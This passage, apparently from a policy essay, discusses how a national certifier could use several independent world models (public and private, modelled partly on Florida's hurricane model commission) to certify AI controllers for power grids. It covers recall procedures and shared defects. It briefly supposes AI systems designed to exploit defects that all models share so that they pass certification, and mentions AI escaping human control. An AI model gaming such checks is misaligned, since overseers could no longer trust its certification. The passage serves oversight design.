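The Texas association publishes each model's results, while Florida's fund keeps them confidential at the providers' request and publishes only the combination. A certifier should publish each model's results, as the Texas association does, because differences between them show where to investigate.

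### A public model among private ones

Florida law requires insurers to supply data on their losses and insured property for a public hurricane model (*Fla. Stat. 627.06281*). The state's insurance regulator can use the model to review insurers' proposed premiums, and insurers may use it too. The public model has to meet the same standards as the private ones, and the commission has accepted it under every set of standards since 2006. Teams at eight universities, a consulting firm and federal hurricane researchers developed the public flood model, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

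A public model gives the regulator an estimate from a team that no insurer chose. It may also have better data, because a law can require every insurer to contribute. But as Dusseau and colleagues note, companies often build their models from published research, so a mistake in that research could affect public and private models alike.

Florida's insurers can choose among the accepted models but may not adjust the results. Letting an AI developer choose would be more dangerous, because a developer seeking a certificate would nearly always prefer a low estimate of risk, while an insurer might prefer a high one to justify higher premiums or a low one to attract customers.

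### A common language for rival models

Florida can compare its models because they all report losses in dollars. World models of a power grid would be harder to compare because they may describe the grid in different mathematical languages. One provider might use differential equations for how lines heat up, and another might use a Markov process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

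Ammann hopes to solve this with a "meta-ontology", a mathematical foundation in which people and AI agents could express and combine all of these languages. ARIA's researchers are looking for it in category theory, a branch of mathematics that can treat differently written models as diagrams of objects and the relations between them. Ammann compares the goal to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model of data, which led to the database language SQL.

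SQL lets people run the same query on databases from rival companies, but it does not make their records agree. Similarly, a common modelling language would let a certifier run one query on three grid models, but the three answers could still differ. It might also reveal differences in how the models treat uncertainty, since Ammann wants the language to handle both probabilities and cases where nobody can assign one. If one model put the risk of a blackout at 0.1% and another gave only a range of 0 to 1%, the certifier would still need a rule for comparing them.

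A certifier could also protect trade secrets with zero-knowledge proofs, which Ammann mentions. These can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A provider might use one to prove that a certificate came from the approved version of its model while keeping the model private. The proof would not show that the model is right about storms, so auditors would still need to examine the model, as they do in Florida.

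### A network of independent labs

Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, suggests one way to organise and fund several providers. A network of non-profit labs in several democracies would develop AI to defend humanity against AI systems that escape human control. Governments would supply most of the money but would not run the labs. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards for all the labs and might pool their computing power.

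Bengio argues that a company would have commercial reasons to compromise on safety and to keep its discoveries to itself. A government might use the technology to gain military or political power. Public money from several countries would reduce both problems. It would also make providers of world models independent of the developers they assess.

Avoiding a single point of failure is one of the central ideas in Bengio's *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*. The failures he has in mind are a lab losing control of its AI or a democracy collapsing. He wants the labs to share their progress so that, if one fails, the others have AI that is at least as capable.

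For world models, that sharing could create the single point of failure it is meant to prevent. If eight labs exchange data, code and methods, they may all make the same mistake about storms. They could instead share test cases and error reports, but keep their models and data separate until the certifier has compared their predictions. They would also need to be more open to outsiders than Bengio proposes. He wants to keep defensive research confidential so that attackers can't study it, but a world model benefits from critics looking for its mistakes.

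### A combined system for AI world models

A national certifier could combine these ideas. Suppose it must certify AI controllers for forty grid operators, with a limit of one in 1,000 on the yearly risk of a major blackout. It has one public world model and three private ones.

| Part of the system | Rule |
|---|---|
| Common format | Every model accepts the same description of a grid and reports the same basic results, such as line temperatures and blackout risk. Providers choose their own methods and may add detail. |
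| Shared test cases | Providers practise on published storms and an invented grid. The certifier tests their models on unpublished storms and publishes all the results side by side. |
| Declared dependencies | Each provider lists the data, code, AI models and main assumptions behind its model, with version numbers. |
| Assigned providers | The certifier pays the private providers and assigns one at random after a developer submits its finished system. |
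| Public benchmark model | A publicly funded team maintains an open model. Developers can design with it, and every system must pass it. |
| Recall | When someone finds an error in a model or a declared dependency, the certifier rechecks every certificate that relies on it. |

Each controller must therefore pass under both the public model and the assigned model. Developers can design for the public model, so the assigned one provides the main protection, and its provider should keep it unpublished while it is in use.

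Random assignment can be unfair when providers disagree. Suppose a controller's yearly risk is 1 in 4,000 under the public model, 1 in 1,500 under provider A's model, 1 in 1,400 under B's and 1 in 600 under C's. The controller would pass if the certifier drew A or B and fail if it drew C. The certifier could make the result depend less on the draw by running all three private models whenever the first result is within a factor of three of the limit. Here any draw would trigger the extra runs, and the certifier would investigate why C's estimate is higher before deciding.

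The public model would be useful here mainly as a common point of comparison and as a model that small developers and outside critics can use for free. Its purpose differs from that of Florida's public model, which the regulator can use to check proposals based on private models.

### Recalling certificates after an error

Florida's commission has a procedure for cases where insurers are using a model that differs from the one it accepted. The provider must report the difference without delay, explain its cause, and give loss estimates from before and after the correction. The consequences depend on how much the estimates change.

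| Type | Effect of the difference | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| I | No estimate changes | The provider documents the difference and the model stays accepted |
| II | Average losses change by no more than 1% in any ZIP code, and estimates of rare large losses stay the same to three significant digits | The provider has 14 days to correct the model before the commission suspends it |
| III | Any larger change | The commission suspends the model at once and withdraws acceptance if the provider does not correct it within 60 days |

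The deadlines and the focus on results would suit world models, but a fixed 1% threshold would not. If a controller's certified risk is 1 in 1,005, a 1% increase puts it over the limit of 1 in 1,000. A controller with a risk of 1 in 10,000 would still pass if its risk tripled. The certifier should instead rerun the verifier and check which certificates still hold.

The list of dependencies shows which controllers an error could affect. If provider B finds a programming error in its model, the certifier has to recheck the roughly thirteen controllers assigned to B. An error in the public model affects all forty, as does an error in weather records that all four models use, even if no provider made a mistake.

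Rival providers also need to know about the error. In Florida, a provider that finds a mistake in its hurricane model must also correct it in its flood model if the flood model is likely to contain the same mistake. A certifier could extend this duty to rival providers by publishing a short description of the error, such as "the model treats the failures of neighbouring lines as unrelated", and giving every provider two weeks to report whether its own model does the same.

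Immediate suspension would be harder to manage in a power grid than in insurance. A Florida insurer can switch to another accepted model for its next set of premiums, but operators can't stop running the grid while the verifier works through forty certificates. The certifier could restrict the AI systems instead of switching them off. If the error concerns storms, for example, controllers might keep running in calm weather and hand over to a backup when forecasters expect high winds.

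Recall also depends on someone reporting the error. In Florida that is usually the provider, which has a reason to delay reporting or play down the error because a large one risks immediate suspension. Competition could help, because rivals gain from exposing each other's mistakes. The certifier could let any provider submit a test case, run it on every model without revealing the models' code, and pay a reward if the test exposes a serious error.

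### Errors that the standard itself spreads

A common standard can put the same mistake into every model. For example, Florida requires every hurricane model to use land-cover data consistent with the same national database. Land cover affects how quickly wind slows as it moves inland. If the database wrongly shows trees where a developer has cleared them, every model may predict too little wind for the houses nearby, and comparing the models would not reveal the error.

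The earlier review example shows how these effects might balance. Three models each receive one unit of review effort, which leaves 55% of unshared defects and 17% of shared ones. The other numbers are assumptions. Without a common format, 10% of all defects are shared, and the certifier can compare only final verdicts, which exposes half of the unshared defects left after review. A common format raises the shared portion to 30%, but comparison then exposes 90% of the remaining unshared defects.

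| | All defects that survive | Shared defects that survive |
|---|---|---|
| No common format | 26% | 1.7% |
| Common format | 9% | 5.0% |

The standard removes two-thirds of the surviving defects but triples the number that all three models share. Shared defects are the most dangerous, because a system that exploits them will pass certification whichever provider's model the certifier uses. A certifier should therefore review the standard as rigorously as it would review a single reference model. It should also keep the standard short, since each extra requirement could introduce the same error into every model.

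Some requirements can apply to the tests alone. The certifier could ask providers to run the shared tests twice, once with a common set of weather records and once with the records they consider best. Differences between providers' results in the first run would come from their models. Comparing each provider's two runs would show how much the records matter. For actual certificates, each provider would use the records it considers best. Florida's land-cover rule could work this way too.

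The software behind a common format needs the same care. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to store a theorem only after checking its proof, so a faulty proof checker could accept a false result for every provider. Separate teams can write their own checkers for the same proofs, which is much easier than building separate models of a power grid.

Florida's experience suggests that a common standard does not make models identical. The commission has had flood standards since 2017, but estimates from models submitted under them differed by a factor of thirteen. This spread does not show that the models' errors are independent, because all of the estimates could be too low by different amounts. The commission's procedure does not measure how often accepted models are wrong about the same storms, and a certifier of AI systems would need to add that test.

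### What it would cost

In the review example, a certifier had three units of effort for a single model. The combined system would need six if the certifier spent three on the public model and one on each private model. If a unit is a year's work by a small team, the extra three units come to about four weeks of that team's time for each of the forty operators. This estimate excludes the work of building the models, collecting data and reviewing the standard.

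The certifier could instead spend all six units on one model. Which choice is better depends on whether reviewers can find every defect given enough time. The table shows the share of the public model's defects that would remain. It assumes that 30% of these defects are also in the private models, that comparing the models exposes 90% of the rest, and that a shared defect found in any model is corrected in all of them.

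| | Six units on one model | Six units on the combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can find every defect | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Reviewers can never find one defect in five | 20% | 8% |

One model is a better use of effort if reviewers need only more time to find its mistakes. Additional models are worth building when some mistakes look reasonable to every reviewer and only a conflicting prediction reveals them. KCC's flood model may be an example, since it passed Florida's review of its methods but its results differ noticeably from those of competing models.

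Qualified people may be the scarcest resource. In November 2025, five of the Florida commission's twelve seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. The eleven-member audit team still had experts in all three fields, but the commission that votes on its findings had lost much of its own expertise. A certifier of AI systems would have to compete with the companies it oversees for similar experts.

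A certifier could therefore start with the public model and one private provider, and use the common format to keep the market open to other providers. It could add a provider when tests on unpublished storms show that a new model gets some cases right that the existing ones get wrong. For an AI system used by only one or two operators, the fixed costs might never be worthwhile, and a single well-reviewed model with a separate benchmark would be more practical.
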